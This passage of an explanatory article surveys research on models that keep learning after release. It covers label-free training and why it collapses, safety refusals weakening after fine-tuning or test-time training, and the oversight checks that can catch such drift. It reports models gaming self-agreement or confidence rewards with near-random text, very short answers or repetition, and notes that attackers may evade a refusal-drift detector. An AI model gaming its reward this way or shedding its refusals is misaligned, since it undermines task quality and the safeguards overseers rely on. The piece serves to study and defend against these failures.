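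This can still improve a model whose most common answers are usually right. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. At its peak, average accuracy on separate competition problems was about double the original model's, and on two of the training sets the method matched training with correct answers. On the third, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then fell sharply. The reward jumped at the same time because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees agreement.

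*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, but they failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

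He and colleagues also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using its confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Collapse depends on the number of training problems. Ding, He and colleagues found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and unstable with 512 or more. Their explanation is that the parameters specific to one problem receive only a small share of the training signal, while shared parameters receive a signal from every problem. If a shared parameter begins to favour one answer, that bias can grow until the model settles on answers to most problems. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each, so the bias has more time to spread.

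Removing the shared direction from a small transformer prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But Ding's forecasts for individual runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. If the mechanism carries over to large models, one set of weights that learns from all users' problems would be at greater risk of collapse than an adapter that learns from a few.

However, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) points out that training without labels often recovers most of the improvement from training with them. In one example, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. The paper argues that wrong votes do little harm when their errors point in different directions, because the errors partly cancel within a batch. Wrong votes become dangerous when the errors on many problems point the same way, as Ding's model also predicts.

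Shafayat et al. recommend stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak. He et al. see more promise in rewards from outside the model, such as running a program or checking a formal proof. Both remedies bring back an external standard, so they only work on tasks where one is available.

### Losing safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can weaken those refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made them substantially less safe, though fine-tuning on harmful material reduced safety more. The mathematics problems include no requests that the model should refuse, so the training loss does nothing to preserve refusals, just as a loss at x = 1 did nothing to protect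 the output at x = 3.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), earlier work attributes this to a few unusual training examples whose gradients conflict with safety, overly aggressive training settings, or the curvature of the loss. The paper argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests to a refusal. On this view, the model can easily lose its refusals but can also recover them. During training, *RefusalGuard* preserves the internal pattern associated with refusal, which limits the damage while still letting the model learn the mathematics.

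Updates during inference can have the same effect. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) had models train on each harmful request alone for a few gradient steps before answering it. The share of requests that led to at least one unsafe answer in ten attempts rose from 4% to 17% on average, although the two largest models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, hardly changed. The main test used only 50 requests, and more steps did not always make the result worse. The software reset the weights after each request, so the experiment did not measure how such damage might accumulate.

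### What each check can catch

A safety test before release provides evidence only about the weights tested. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI systems at IBM, told IBM that "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust". A model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users, so a service with a thousand personal adapters would have a thousand variants to test.

A held-out check tests each new version on problems the update did not use. It can catch forgetting and false improvement only in the abilities it measures, and only if the effect is large enough. The reserved test in Fan and colleagues' sessions had a standard error of 1.2 points, so it would rarely detect a loss of 0.2 points, but fifty such losses would add up to 10 points. To catch this kind of drift, developers need to compare each version with the original release as well as the previous one.

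A held-out check also becomes less reliable as it is used to test more edits. If each useless edit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty will pass. Fan and colleagues limit this problem by testing only one edit per session on the reserved problems.

Antonelli and colleagues propose that providers keep a private set of harmful answers and measure the probability the model assigns to them before and after an update. A sharp increase suggests that the update has weakened refusals. The check detected their basic attacks with few false alarms, but they expect attackers who know about it to evade it.

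Rollback, which restores an earlier version, limits the damage once somebody has noticed it, but it can't take back answers that users have already received. Fan and colleagues say that people can read and undo a model's edits "like a commit" (a recorded change to software), The Rio Times reports. But the code for an edit is not always enough to reverse it. If an edit removes 5% of a direction from a matrix, software can scale the rest back up, apart from rounding errors, but if it removes all of that direction, restoring it requires a saved copy of the old weights. Undoing one edit in a long series is harder still, because later edits may depend on it.

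An update log records the training text, the loss, the weights that changed and the test results. It doesn't prevent faults, but it helps investigators find which update introduced a fault and which users were affected. For a gradient step, the text and the loss are more informative than the millions of small weight changes. The model's written rationale is less reliable evidence, because the model may be wrong about why its edit worked.

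A person who reviews each change can catch a badly chosen goal, which automatic tests would miss if they measured the same goal. According to The Rio Times, Fan and colleagues want every new version a model makes of itself to be "evaluated, for safety as well as for the task, and confirmed by a person". Their experiments measured accuracy and whether the model finished its answers, but did not test safety.

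A person can reasonably review one edit from a session of several hours, but nobody could review updates made every 1,000 tokens across thousands of conversations. Instead, people could approve the update procedure and its limits in advance, then review a version before its changes become permanent. The reviewer would still depend on tests, since people can tell little about how a model will behave from a list of altered weights.

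### Whether lasting updates are worth the cost

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is among those who consider continual learning, the ability to keep building on past knowledge, a main missing capability. He first gives the argument against needing it in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Employees may take six months to become useful, but a model that could hold six months of work in its context might not need to change its weights.

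Patel doubts that this will be enough. Current training works best on tasks that a model can practise thousands of times in identical copies of an environment. A model cannot practise building a business or winning a court case this way, and the results may take months or years. Models could learn these skills from their real work, but today that experience does not update their weights. Patel also argues that a cache that grows with every new experience does not scale, and that compressing experience into weights helps people and models generalise.

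The size of the cache supports part of his argument. A model with 80 layers that stores 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values per token in each layer would need about 328 kB per token at 16-bit precision. An employee who read and wrote 50,000 tokens a day would go through 6 million in 120 working days. Caching them would take about 2 TB, compared with 168 MB for the adapter described earlier. But Saka's retrieval tests showed that the cache keeps details that weight updates lose, and a model can look up written notes without keeping all of them in its context.

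Transformer quotes several people who are less worried. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems with better context to become indistinguishable from human learners without a new algorithm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models could transform society even if they never learned continually. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the problem is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, however, agrees with Patel.

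Transformer also sees an advantage in frozen weights, at least for now. If every piece of feedback changed a model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training.

The evidence favours context and stored notes over lasting updates for recalling what somebody said last month. The case for lasting updates is stronger for skills that develop over many tasks, but no experiment described here has shown a deployed model improving in this way for months. Patel's argument doesn't require a model to update itself during a conversation. A provider could collect experience with users' permission, train a new version offline with replay, and test it before release. That would be slower and less personal, but everyone would use a version that had passed the same tests.
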